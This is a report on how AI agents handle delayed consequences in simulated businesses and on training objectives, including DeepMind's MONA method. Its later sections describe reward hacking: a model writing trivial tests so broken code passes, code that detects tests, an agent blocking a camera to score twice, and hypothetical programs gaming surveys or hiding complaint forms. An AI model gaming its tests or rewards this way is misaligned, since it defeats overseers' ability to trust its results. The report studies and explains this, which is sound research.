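Bansal and colleagues tested 16 models three times on each of the 18 tasks and obtained 859 complete quarters. Only three models made more profit on average than the fixed buying rule. The table gives average profit per quarter for those three, the rule and three of the models that made less than the rule.

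| Buyer | All 18 tasks | Normal (6 tasks) | Customers react to shortfalls (12 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 | $10,145 | $6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 | $9,346 | $6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 | $12,545 | $4,640 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 | $10,051 | $4,592 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $907 | $9,401 | −$3,340 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −$3,036 | $7,745 | −$8,426 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$8,667 | −$117 | −$12,942 |

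The scripted expert made $10,795 and the solver $16,923.

The last two columns help separate trouble with delayed harm from general weakness. Claude Opus 5.5 was only $650 behind the rule in normal quarters but more than $7,900 behind in the others. It would have looked almost as good as the rule in a test with only normal quarters. GPT-6 Luna lost money even in normal quarters, so a large part of its poor result was not caused by customers' reactions.

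The fixed rule doesn't detect delayed harm either. It does well partly because it buys enough produce. All nine models that Bansal and colleagues studied in detail bought 5 to 42 percent less than the rule, and runs that bought less earned less. Buying too little leaves more customers without enough produce, so part of the damage came from under-buying rather than from ignoring later consequences.

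### Writing down a problem and acting on it

The detailed study includes 323 quarters in which customers reacted to shortfalls. In 69 of them (21.4 percent), the model correctly wrote that orders were falling because of its own earlier shortfalls. In 12 of those 69 (about one in six, or 3.7 percent of all 323), it also protected all six customers within three mornings of writing this.

Grok 4.7 recorded the link in 26 quarters but never acted on it within three days, while orders from unprotected customers fell by more than 80 percent. In one quarter, Claude Opus 5.5 detected on day 33 that orders were shrinking and attributed the decline to outside demand. It turned on protection on day 71.

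In the clearest success, Gemini 4 Argon protected two customers on day 2. On day 10 it found that these two were ordering as much as before, while orders from the four unprotected customers had fallen by about half. It protected the other four that morning. The four had in effect served as the holdout group in a small experiment, although the agent may not have planned it as one.

Models also protected customers in some of the quarters outside the 3.7 percent. By day 14 of the quarters in which only customers changed their behaviour, Gemini 4 Argon was already protecting everyone, and GPT-6 Astra was protecting 94 percent of what customers ordered. A model that protects customers early has few falling orders to explain, but its quarters still count among the 323.

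The normal versions also provide a baseline for judging whether the models learned from lost orders. None of the nine models showed a clear extra rise in protection when customers reacted, though this comparison can't detect anything a model learned in the first two weeks. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, raised its level of protection by 13 percentage points between day 14 and day 88 when customers reacted. It raised protection by 26 points in normal quarters, when there was nothing to respond to, so the 13-point rise isn't evidence that it was responding to the lost orders.

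Models also failed to act on their own demand forecasts. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model wrote down a forecast, it stocked less than 60 percent of the forecast amount. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, noted that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days, then ran out again on nine of the next ten days. When Bansal and colleagues replayed such episodes with the orders the notes implied, the quarter's value rose by 1.3 to 2.7 percent of sales.

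A model's written reasons don't fully explain why it acts. Most commercial providers release only summaries of a model's reasoning. In 91 cases, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol wrote in its notebook why it had held back an order, but the summaries left the reason out. Someone who relied on the summaries could wrongly conclude that the model hadn't noticed the problem.

Deb and Krishnan tested the gap between diagnosis and action more directly in July 2026. Their simulated importer faces hidden problems over 26 weeks, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, and has to explain every order in writing. They compare its cost with those of a simple ordering rule and the fair reference policy:

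skill = (rule's cost − agent's cost) / (rule's cost − reference's cost)

In one run, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, which gives Claude Sonnet 5 a skill score of 0.26. A negative score means the simple rule would have been cheaper than the model.

All four models named 84 to 88 percent of the problems, usually in the week they began. Yet average skill was 0.62 for GPT-5.4, 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 5, −0.13 for Grok 4.5 and −0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The models made errors of ordering too little and ordering too much. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported a congested port but counted 104 units stuck behind it as available stock, so it ordered nothing and had empty shelves for four weeks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by ordering 80 more units, although it already had 117 on the way and sold about 20 a week. After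 the canal reopened, the model had to pay to hold the surplus.

Models named problems far more often in *STOCKTAKE* than in SMB Bench, probably in part because its instructions described the six things that could go wrong and required an explanation every week. The retailer could similarly give its program the list of stocks and ask it to report on each one. But ports and canals behave the same whatever the importer does, so *STOCKTAKE*, unlike SMB Bench, can't show whether an agent recognises harm that it caused itself. Each result also comes from a single run per model and scenario, and Deb and Krishnan both work for the company QpiAI.

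### Training a model on late consequences

Bansal and colleagues also tried to teach Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model whose weights anyone can download, to handle delayed effects. Two early attempts with related models failed. When they rewarded good individual decisions about onions, the scores for those decisions rose but profit over the full quarter fell, because products share delivery charges, storage and cash. When they trained a model to imitate 65,235 actions from the best runs, 17 of 24 trial runs broke down before the end of the quarter, mostly because the model issued badly formed commands.

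The researchers settled on a replay method. They restored a morning between days 60 and 85 of a recorded run and let the model continue from there four times. A continuation scored 1 if it ended with more profit than the original run and 0 otherwise. Training made the choices in the successful continuations more likely. If all four succeeded or all four failed, the model learned nothing from that morning, which happened with 8 of the 16 mornings.

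They then compared the trained and untrained models over 12 quarters each at a business neither had seen. The trained model switched protection off once per quarter on average, compared with 5.8 times for the untrained model. It lost more than $10,000 in one quarter, while the untrained model did so in three. Its average loss was $4,495, compared with $5,984 for the untrained model, a difference of $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133.

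The profit gain could therefore be zero. The fall in severe losses is also uncertain. If the four bad quarters had been spread at random among the 24, the trained model would have had one or none of them about 30 percent of the time. The selection rule that the researchers had set in advance favoured the untrained model at the business they used for development.

The instructions told both models to protect every customer from the first morning, so the comparison shows whether training made a model follow a rule more consistently. It doesn't show that the model learned to discover delayed harm. The model recognised the effects of empty shelves about 85 percent of the time both before and after training. It also trained only on the last 5 to 30 days of a quarter, which would be far too short for effects like those of brand advertising to appear.

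Protecting customers also led the trained model to overspend on emergency produce. It spent $11,868 a quarter, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra at the same business. Nearly 90 percent of this spending came after it had passed up cheaper wholesale offers that it could afford. Its instructions had also told it to keep stocks small, which may have left it dependent on emergency supplies.

An earlier comparison shows that protection can reduce profit when there is nothing to protect against. Bansal and colleagues gave the untrained model new instructions that included automatic protection and smaller stocks. Average profit rose by $10,616 in quarters where only customers reacted but fell by $9,346 in normal ones. Each figure comes from only a handful of runs, but the researchers would have missed the loss if they had tested only the harmful version.

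Bansal and colleagues work for Oro AI and developed the simulator with an industry partner, GetASAP, so they have an interest in showing that the simulator can improve a model. They do, however, plainly report the failed attempts and the uncertainty of the profit gain.

### A 500-day software company

CEO-Bench covers a longer period of 500 simulated days. An agent starts a subscription software company with $1 million and no customers, then sets prices and manages advertising, research and support. Research takes days or weeks to improve the product, and poor service drives customers away later. The agent can't see how satisfied customers are and has to work it out from cancellations, complaints and sales.

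In results from July 2026, Chen and colleagues at Princeton University ran each of 16 models three times. Only three models finished any run with more than the starting $1 million. Claude Fable 5 reached $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 $2.4 million. A simple rule that fixed prices, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted capacity to recent use finished with $15.8 million.

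These are each model's best results. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs went bankrupt around day 190. The rule had an advantage because the people who built the simulator also wrote the rule, tried many settings and reported the best one. The models started without any practice in the simulator, so losing to this rule is weaker evidence of poor judgement than losing to an untuned one.

Every simulated week, the agents also had to forecast their cash four weeks ahead. During the first four weeks, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 made much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20. This suggests that the stronger models better understood the effects of their decisions, but the comparison covers only five models, and the stronger ones may just be better at everything. The retailer could similarly ask its program, before each large cut, to forecast awareness and sales a year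 later. In a simulation, the retailer can check the forecast the same day.

Models face other difficulties besides delay. When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, none of the models they tested finished with more cash than it started with. They conclude that models struggle to coordinate decisions even towards a short-term goal. But even a well-run new company may need more than 50 days to recover what it spends on winning customers. The simple rule's result over the same 50 days would help to settle which explanation is right.

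The software that connects a model to the simulator also affects performance. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took fewer steps per simulated day and did worse when they ran inside the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. The retailer should therefore test the exact combination of model, instructions and software that it plans to use.

### What other simulations add

In *RetailBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had seven models run a simulated supermarket for up to 180 days. The models could see suppliers' prices immediately, but poor quality only showed up later, as returns and bad reviews. Across all runs, they chose the cheapest supplier 55.6 percent of the time and the one with the best quality 21.5 percent of the time. The cheapest supplier is sometimes the right choice, but a reference policy with full information, which took quality into account, had a return rate of 2 percent,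 compared with 6 to 13 percent for the models. Only GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept the shop open for the full 180 days in their best runs.

In *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), 15 models each ran a cross-border trading business ten times, and 51 percent of the runs lost money. The researchers also checked whether an agent could gain by neglecting a task in their simulator, comparing a sensible policy with one that ignored the task and one that took a shortcut. The sensible policy always did best, but its advantage varied. Careful pricing earned $50,300 more than an extreme markup, whereas answering customers carefully earned only $5,700 more than ignoring them. An agent could therefore neglect customer service and still score well. The retailer should run the same check on its own simulator, because if neglecting an activity barely lowers the score there, a good score is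 weak evidence of how the program would treat that activity.

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) focuses on memory and gave 12 models a simulated start-up to run for a year. Clients' trust builds up slowly and makes later work easier, but about a third of clients secretly demand far more work than agreed. An agent can identify these clients only from its past failures, and it can see only its last 20 turns and any notes it has kept. How much a model used its notes was the strongest predictor of success, yet in two-thirds of the runs the model wrote no list of clients to avoid. This doesn't prove that notes caused the success, because more capable models may also take better notes.

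In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play all four roles in the beer game from Sterman's experiment. The best setup, which used the small model Qwen-3 4B, had costs in the game up to 80 percent lower than those of student teams. But costs could vary widely between identical games. Over 30 games with the same customer orders, GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927 and its highest was 8,644.

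Using the most common of 10 or even 100 answers from a model didn't make its orders more stable, which suggests that the instability comes from how the model decides rather than from occasional slips. Limiting each agent's budget reduced GPT-5 mini's average cost by 25 percent. Training Qwen-3 4B on the game reduced its average cost from 1,585 to 952 and its worst cost from 2,847 to 1,353. A retailer that tested its program only once might see an unusually good run, so it needs perhaps 30 runs in each world and should look at the worst result as well as the average.

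Asking a system business questions is a poor substitute for such tests. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench*, gave agents only the retailer's role in the beer game, and found that good scores on questions about finance and business didn't reliably carry over to the game. In some settings, people are harder to match than simple rules. In *MerchantBench* (2026), which used 48 runs of an online shop, each covering a year, the best combination of model and software ended with 27.3 percent of the human participants' average net assets.

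The table shows how far the best model fell short of a strong reference policy in five of these simulations.

| Simulation | Built by | Best model | Its result | Reference result | What the reference policy knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetailBench, June 2026 | Zhang and colleagues, partly at the finance company Ant Group | GPT-5.5 | Net worth of 24,351 | 131,510 | Hidden facts about the shop |
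| CEO-Bench, July 2026 | Chen and colleagues, Princeton | Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million (best run) | $15.8 million | Settings tuned in the simulator |
| STOCKTAKE, July 2026 | Deb and Krishnan, QpiAI | GPT-5.4 | Skill of 0.62 | 1.00 | The agent's reports, plus the true probabilities |
| Business Arena, August 2026 | Pan and colleagues, Alibaba | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $188,488 | $436,195 | Only what agents could see |
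| SMB Bench, November 2026 | Bansal and colleagues, Oro AI | GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 | $10,795 | Only what agents could see, plus wholesalers' usual practices |

The rows aren't comparable with each other, and only one of the five, SMB Bench, includes GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models. Some of the builders have a commercial stake. For example, Alibaba's marketplace supplied the product data for Business Arena, and He and colleagues built YC-Bench at the company Collinear AI.

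### How far to trust a simulated result

A simulator contains only the delays that its builders thought of. If the retailer's simulation includes goodwill but leaves out the estate agents who recommend the shop, a program could pass the test and still lose those recommendations permanently. Failing is more informative than passing, because a program that can't handle a delay the builders included will probably struggle with one that nobody expected.

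The choice of tasks also affects the results. Bansal and colleagues started with 42 candidate tasks and kept one only if the buyer could do something about the delayed harm and ignoring it cost at least 0.25 percent of normal revenue in four or more of the six businesses. These conditions are sensible for a test, but they mean the results can't show how often delayed harm occurs in real businesses. The conditions can also exclude slow effects. For example, Bansal and colleagues dropped the task involving walk-in shoppers' reactions to empty shelves because those reactions cost only 0.06 percent of revenue in 90 days, although a similar effect might matter a great deal over several years.

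A poor score may have nothing to do with delay. In 15 of its 54 runs, Gemini 4 Argon went 40 days or more without saving a note, and it often failed to recover when the simulator rejected an entry for being too long. Without notes, an agent would lose information about a late effect even if it had identified the effect correctly. If the retailer's program fails, the retailer should first check how the program performs in world B and whether its commands worked. The retailer can then use replay to see whether the program had enough information to act in time.

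Finally, if the retailer adjusts the program after every failure and retests it in the same two worlds, the program will eventually pass, perhaps only because its instructions now suit those worlds rather than the business. *StoreBench* (2026), a commerce simulation from October, guards against this by keeping its simulator and all its evaluation tasks private. It releases the scoring code and some sample runs so that others can check the scoring.

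The retailer could ask someone outside the project to prepare a few worlds that the program's developers never see. Their monthly decay rates might run from 2 percent, where advertising is very profitable, to 20 percent, where it loses money. Some should include a delay that isn't on the retailer's list. Before the first run, the retailer should write down the largest loss it would accept in any one world, because a disastrous run is easy to excuse afterwards if the average is good.

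## Choosing an objective that counts delayed effects

If the furniture retailer's program forecasts well in the simulated business but still cuts profitable advertising, the retailer has to change what the program maximises. It can count results over a longer period, penalise the program for reducing goodwill, set a minimum for advertising spending, or have someone score each decision by how useful it is likely to be later.

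### A longer window or a higher discount factor

Lengthening the window is the easiest change, because it only means altering a setting. In the goodwill example, a program with an accurate model keeps the advertising once its window reaches 14 months or its monthly discount factor exceeds 0.952. The retailer doesn't have to put a value on goodwill. A longer window can also catch recorded effects that nobody thought to list.

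A higher discount factor also gives a program more incentive to gather information. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner whose objective includes only rewards with one whose objective also includes reducing uncertainty. On two test problems where it helps to observe several times before acting, the planners behaved alike at discount factors of 0.90 and 0.95. At 0.99, the second planner's success rate was higher by 7 percentage points on one problem and 22 on the other. The retailer's regional trial is an observation of this kind, since it costs money for a year before the result is useful.

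However, a longer window makes it harder to tell what each action achieved. Suppose the retailer's monthly profit varies randomly by about $30,000, and the program uses total profit to estimate what one month's $100,000 of brand advertising was worth.

| Window | Average gain from the month's advertising | Typical random variation in total profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | −$90,000 | $30,000 |
| 14 months | +$2,500 | $112,000 |
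| 48 months | +$83,000 | $208,000 |
| 120 months | +$99,600 | $329,000 |

The one-month window gives a clear but wrong answer. The four-year window is right on average, but its random variation is two and a half times the effect, so the program would need about 25 such comparisons to reduce the typical error to half the effect. Beyond about four years, extra months add noise faster than they add effect.

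Researchers who train language models on long tasks have the same problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the problem, says that when one final score covers more decisions, training adjusts all of them without identifying which one mattered. The amount of noise also depends on the task and the training method, so it can't be predicted from the horizon alone. Another survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), gives this difficulty as the reason scoring intermediate steps has become a central problem in the field.

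A program can avoid some of the noise by predicting later results with a model, but the model's errors build up. *HaM-World* (2026) reports that the best planning horizon in tests on four simulated control tasks was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, results on three of the tasks were 8.8 to 85.8 percent worse than at the planner's normal setting.

The more data a program has, the further ahead it can usefully plan. *POMRL* (2022) defines the effective planning horizon as 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so a factor of 0.95 corresponds to 20 steps and 0.99 to 100. A program that has to estimate its model from limited data can do better with a lower discount factor than the one its owner cares about. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that fewer policies can look optimal when the factor is low, so chance errors in the model are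 less likely to make a bad policy look best.

Choosing a long enough planning horizon is difficult when a stock changes slowly, as a retailer's goodwill does. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (De-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues, 2026) simulates batteries that store electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. The best planning horizon became shorter as price forecasts became less reliable. Fast batteries fill and empty within hours, so distant prices hardly affect their best schedule. Slow batteries need a longer horizon, which depends on less reliable forecasts. Goodwill is like a very slow battery, so the retailer would need a long horizon and forecasts that it can't make well.

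In *Learning to Spend*, Pathak, Shyamal and colleagues (2026) simulated a company dividing a fixed marketing budget over the 12 weeks of a quarter. They used model predictive control, in which a program plans several weeks ahead, carries out only the first week of the plan, and then replans using the new results. They compared it with a simple rule that spread the remaining money according to the previous year's pattern.

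| How the return on spending changed | Planner's result compared with the simple rule |
|---|---|
| No change | −0.4% |
| Unpredictable drift | −0.3% to −0.4% |
| Predictable fall of 5% a week | −3.2% |
| Predictable fall of 10% a week | +4.2% |
| Predictable fall of 15% a week | +11.2% |
| Predictable fall of 20% a week | +14.0% |

Planning helped only when returns fell steeply in a pattern that repeated every quarter, because the planner could then move money to the early weeks. Sales in this simulation depend only on the current week's spending, so the results can't show whether such a planner would protect goodwill. They show that looking ahead is of little use to a program that can't forecast what will change.

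Longer horizons also let a program gain from plans whose first step looks harmless. Suppose the retailer's program loses points for customer complaints. It could make the complaint form hard to find and later cut customer service. Cutting service alone would bring complaints, and hiding the form alone would gain little, so a program that looks one step ahead has little reason to start. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests, but only as a topic for future work, that models may exploit their scoring more on longer tasks.

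### A price on the stock

The retailer can instead keep the short window and add the value of any change in goodwill to the program's score:

score for month t = profit in month t + p · [G(t+1) − G(t)]

Here p is the price of goodwill, 1/0.05 = $20, which is the total that a dollar of monthly goodwill earns before it fades away. The simulated test charged this price once, at the end, but here it applies every month.

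Now suppose the program stops all brand advertising. It saves $100,000 in the first month, but goodwill falls from $200,000 to $190,000, and the charge for this is 20 × $10,000 = $200,000. The cut leaves the program $100,000 worse off than if it had kept advertising, so even a program that looks only one month ahead rejects it.

The price also cancels out the record profit that follows an advertising cut. Without advertising, goodwill of G brings in G each month and shrinks by 5 percent, for which the charge is 20 × 0.05 × G, or G. All the profit after the cut comes from using up goodwill, so the score is zero in every month, compared with $100,000 a month if the advertising continues.

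The retailer has to charge the program for goodwill that fades naturally, as well as pay it for goodwill it adds. A dollar of advertising adds 10 cents of goodwill, which earns the program $2 at once. Next month that goodwill brings in 10 cents of profit, but it also fades by half a cent, and the retailer charges the program 10 cents for that. The profit and the charge cancel, so the dollar earns $2 in total over any window. If the retailer ignored fading, the program would collect the $2 at the start and then nearly $2 more as the profit arrived.

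If the retailer discounts future money, the price becomes

p = γ / (1 − (1 − δ) · γ)

With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, this is about $18.40. Google similarly changed its ranking rule for search ads to account for an ad's long-run effect.

A program can combine a price with a short plan. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a planner that adds the rewards of the next few steps to an estimate of how valuable its position will be near the end of them. On one simulated task, planning five steps ahead worked much better than planning one, and planning nine eventually performed as well as five. If the retailer is unsure of its price, it could similarly let the program plan a few months ahead, so that the score depends a little less on that price.

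### When the price is wrong

A dollar of advertising adds 10 cents of goodwill, so a one-month program will pay for it if the price p is more than $10. The right price is $20, which leaves plenty of room for error when deciding whether to keep the advertising. But the right price depends directly on the decay rate, which is uncertain. If goodwill faded by 20 percent a month, the right price would be $5 and each advertising dollar would return 50 cents. A program still using a price of $20 would then keep a budget that wastes $50,000 a month.

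The price also affects how much a program spends. With constant returns, the program would buy as much advertising as it could at any price above $10. Suppose instead that the retailer has to spend four times as much to add twice as much goodwill, and that spending $100,000 still adds $10,000 of goodwill. The table shows what a one-month program would spend at different prices when the true value is $20.

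| Price the retailer sets | Monthly advertising | Lifetime return on the month's advertising, less its cost |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| $18 | $81,000 | $99,000 |
| $20 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $22 | $121,000 | $99,000 |
| $30 | $225,000 | $75,000 |
| $40 | $400,000 | $0 |

A 10 percent error in the price reduces the gain by 1 percent, and a 50 percent error reduces it by a quarter. Doubling the price is much worse than halving it, because at double the price the program spends everything the advertising earns. Beyond a certain point, a cautious retailer that sets a high price to protect goodwill would do better with one that is too low.

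Assigning a value to one stock in the objective doesn't protect the others. If the objective includes goodwill but not the condition of the vans, a program designed to cut costs will probably reduce spending on their upkeep.

### When the program can inflate the measured stock

The retailer can't observe goodwill directly, so it would probably base the charge on a monthly survey. Suppose 40 percent of respondents name the retailer, and each percentage point represents $5,000 of monthly goodwill. At a price of $20 per dollar of monthly goodwill, the program earns $100,000 for raising awareness by one point.

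The program might then find that $60,000 of cheap online ads in the week of the survey raises awareness by two points without making anyone more likely to buy a sofa. The two points add $200,000 to its score, so after the cost of the ads, the score is $140,000 higher in the first month. The effect disappears before the next survey, and the score would fall by $200,000 if the program didn't buy the ads again. So it buys them every month, and the retailer spends $720,000 a year on ads that don't sell any more sofas. Awareness has stopped predicting sales, as happens with other surrogates when a system optimises for them.

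Experiments with language models show the same pattern. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) finds that training directly on the visible reward reliably raised that reward but did not improve a hidden measure of safety, and sometimes worsened it. The models settled on strategies that earned reward early, before they had discovered the safe ones. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing on a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would probably like them. The score kept rising, but results on outside benchmarks eventually fell.

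Baldo and colleagues partly fixed this during training. A second language model regularly read samples of the answers and wrote penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to reward, and a judge then applied the penalties to every answer. Training could continue longer and produced better results on outside tests. The retailer could similarly have someone review the program's purchases each month and add a penalty for ads aimed at the survey. It could also hold the survey on random dates withheld from the program. A review only helps with tricks that the reviewer recognises, so the retailer would still need to compare awareness with later sales.

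### Fixed floors

A floor is a minimum the program must meet, such as $80,000 a month for brand advertising or one service per van every 10,000 miles. The retailer can set a floor without knowing the exact decay rate, and anyone can check whether the program has met it.

In the goodwill example, a short-sighted program with an $80,000 floor would spend exactly $80,000. Goodwill would settle at $160,000 and monthly profit at $80,000, instead of a possible $100,000. That is a modest loss compared with stopping the advertising altogether. But if advertising does nothing, as in world B of the simulated tests, the floor wastes $80,000 every month. Over three years, the program could save only $720,000 of the possible $3.6 million.

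Floors are most useful where a loss may be permanent. In the earlier example, estate agents stop recommending the retailer if goodwill falls below $100,000. Near that threshold, losing one more dollar of goodwill could do far more damage than the constant price of $20 implies. Goodwill eventually settles at twice the monthly advertising budget, so a steady budget of $50,000 would bring it down to the threshold. A budget floor of $60,000 would keep goodwill at $120,000 or more, and the price could guide spending above the floor.

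A program can also meet a required minimum without serving its purpose. If the rule is to spend $80,000 on television, the program could buy unpopular slots in the middle of the night, especially if doing so earns it a discount elsewhere. A rule that a minimum number of adults must see the ad would be harder to satisfy this way. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) points out that restricting a program to low-risk actions is a sensible precaution, but that in practice there are usually many ways to reach the same result, so it is hard to write limits that cover them all.

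Limits on how fast a budget may change are a related safeguard, but it is easy to misjudge how much they reduce performance. When returns fell predictably, Pathak and colleagues' planner ended 6 to 7 percent below a planner with perfect knowledge. They attribute this gap to a rule that kept weekly budget changes within 20 percent. But they also say that all policies in a trial faced the same constraints. If that includes the planner with perfect knowledge, the rule can't explain the gap, which would more likely come from their own planner's forecasts or its simplified model of sales.

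### Approval by an overseer

A person may be able to judge that a decision will do harm later even when nobody has measured the stock involved. Google DeepMind developed a training method called MONA that uses such judgements. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", where "myopic" means short-sighted.

MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a program earns a high score in a way its designers wouldn't want. It deals specifically with multi-step reward hacking, where the program needs at least two steps to do this, as with the hidden complaint form. The designers may not recognise such a plan even when they see it, so penalising it afterwards may not work.

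#### The objective

The method changes reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn high rewards. Ordinary training credits each action with its own reward and the later ones:

r(now) + γ · r(next step) + γ² · r(the step after) + …

MONA credits it only with

r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards don't count towards the action at all. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post also titled *MONA*, describe this as getting foresight from the reward instead of from the optimisation.

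For the retailer, r_I would be this month's profit, and r_A might be the marketing director's estimate of how this month's decisions will affect later profit. A director who knew the goodwill equation would give a total cut $200,000 less approval than the full budget, which matches the charge under the price. So a price works like approval if the retailer applies it to the change in goodwill predicted from the spending. If the retailer instead applies it to the change measured later, the score depends on outcomes, which MONA doesn't allow.

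Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval exactly matches the future value of each action under the best policy, a program trained with MONA will follow a best policy. This explains in general why the right price lets a one-month program make a good long-term decision. If the approval instead matches the future value of each action under an expert's policy, the program will do at least as well as the expert. Both results assume exact estimates and perfect training.

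#### What the program has a reason to influence

Another theorem concerns incentives. Farquhar and colleagues draw a diagram with arrows from each action to everything it affects. A program has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward credited to that action.

Under ordinary training, these paths run through all later states and rewards, so a program can gain by hiding the complaint form now if that makes later cuts look harmless. Under MONA, the paths run only through the current state, the immediate reward and the current approval. The program therefore has no incentive to prepare for a later trick, even if it can plan one, but it still has an incentive to influence the overseer's present judgement, for instance with an overoptimistic explanation.

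#### The test-writing experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by having a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, write both the tests and the solution for a programming problem. The model first wrote ten tests. Another copy of the model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The first copy then wrote the solution, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the solution passed, minus a small penalty for long code. A separate set of good tests, not used in training, measured whether the solution worked.

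The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and repeated each kind of training ten times. Both kinds used the same rewards, but ordinary training also credited the test-writing step with the later reward for the code.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model was writing the same easy test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list of numbers, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its solution returned the list unchanged. The tests were correct and the solution passed them all, but it would fail on any unsorted list. Later in training, the model mostly wrote solutions that always returned the same value.

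The model trained with MONA wrote more varied tests and sorted the list properly. It earned less of the reward measured during training but did much better on the separate tests, so anyone who looked only at the training reward would have chosen the wrong model.

#### Longer horizons and imperfect overseers

A second experiment used a grid on which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then score twice. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, and found that it was more likely to block the camera when the horizon was longer. When they added errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, there were some horizons at which the agent got good results without blocking the camera. If the director's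 forecasts are rough, the retailer could similarly let its program optimise over three months instead of one, though each extra month leaves more room for unwanted plans.

The approval in that experiment came from a perfect solution to the game, sometimes with errors added. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced that solution with a program that learned from examples to recognise good and bad behaviour. In the published results for the original method, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5 percent of games, while MONA with perfect approval led to no cheating and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9 percent. The best version of Heath's program also led to no cheating, but it produced the intended behaviour in only 11.9 percent of games.

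This was a small pilot, mostly with one run per setting. The best result came after 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might have helped. Heath acknowledges that the absence of cheating is also weak evidence, because an agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to cheat.

#### Why the approval must not use observed outcomes

The overseer has to judge how useful an action seems without checking what it led to. If the marketing director raised the approval whenever complaints later fell, the program would again gain by hiding the complaint form. At the extreme, an overseer who waited for all the results before basing the approval on them would recreate ordinary training.

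This makes the approval only as good as the overseer's forecast of delayed effects. If the overseer is wrong, the program can work as designed and still cause harm. A director who believes that brand advertising has no lasting effect will approve the cut, and the later loss of sales won't change the program's score. A director under pressure to meet a quarterly target may do the same.

Farquhar and colleagues allow the overseer to use prediction markets, research teams or the program's own explanation. Results from the regional trials should also be acceptable if people design and run the trials without the program, because the program then can't gain by influencing them. The overseer could also run each proposal in a simulated business. Farquhar and colleagues consider this less safe because the program can learn to exploit the simulation, but the program would gain nothing from real-world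 features that the simulation leaves out.

#### Limits and cost in performance

MONA does not prevent tricks that take a single step. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote code that looked for each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers' penalty for long code removed any benefit from doing this, but another task might not have such a penalty. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge. For the retailer, a decision about next month's budget is easier to judge than a complete three-year plan.

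The method also doesn't rule out harmful plans. Each step of a bad plan might look best to the overseer, or a model might pursue goals it learned in some other way. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which looking two steps ahead produces a worse total result than looking one step ahead, so a program's behaviour doesn't change smoothly with its horizon.

Designers who use MONA get less multi-step hacking but give up good plans that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would probably not have found the famous move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, made in 2016, which experts first took for a mistake. A program trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way, so MONA is worthwhile only if the measured reward is unreliable. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of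 the time and recommended better monitoring first.

The retailer's case is somewhat different, because short-term profit is already known to be an unreliable measure of success. But no published experiment has tested MONA on advertising or maintenance, and its language-model tasks had only two steps. The evidence supports separating the program's short horizon from the overseer's long one, but provides little information on how well overseers can predict the loss of goodwill.

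### Short-sighted learners that still influence the future

A company that relies on a short horizon also has to check that its training method produces one. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a training method can fail to do so. They studied programs that change their own future inputs, such as a news recommender that makes its readers' interests easier to predict.

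One of their tests was a simple game in which a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating subtracts half a point now and adds a full point in the next round, much as advertising costs money now and brings in more later. With a discount factor of 0, the program should ignore the next round and never cooperate.

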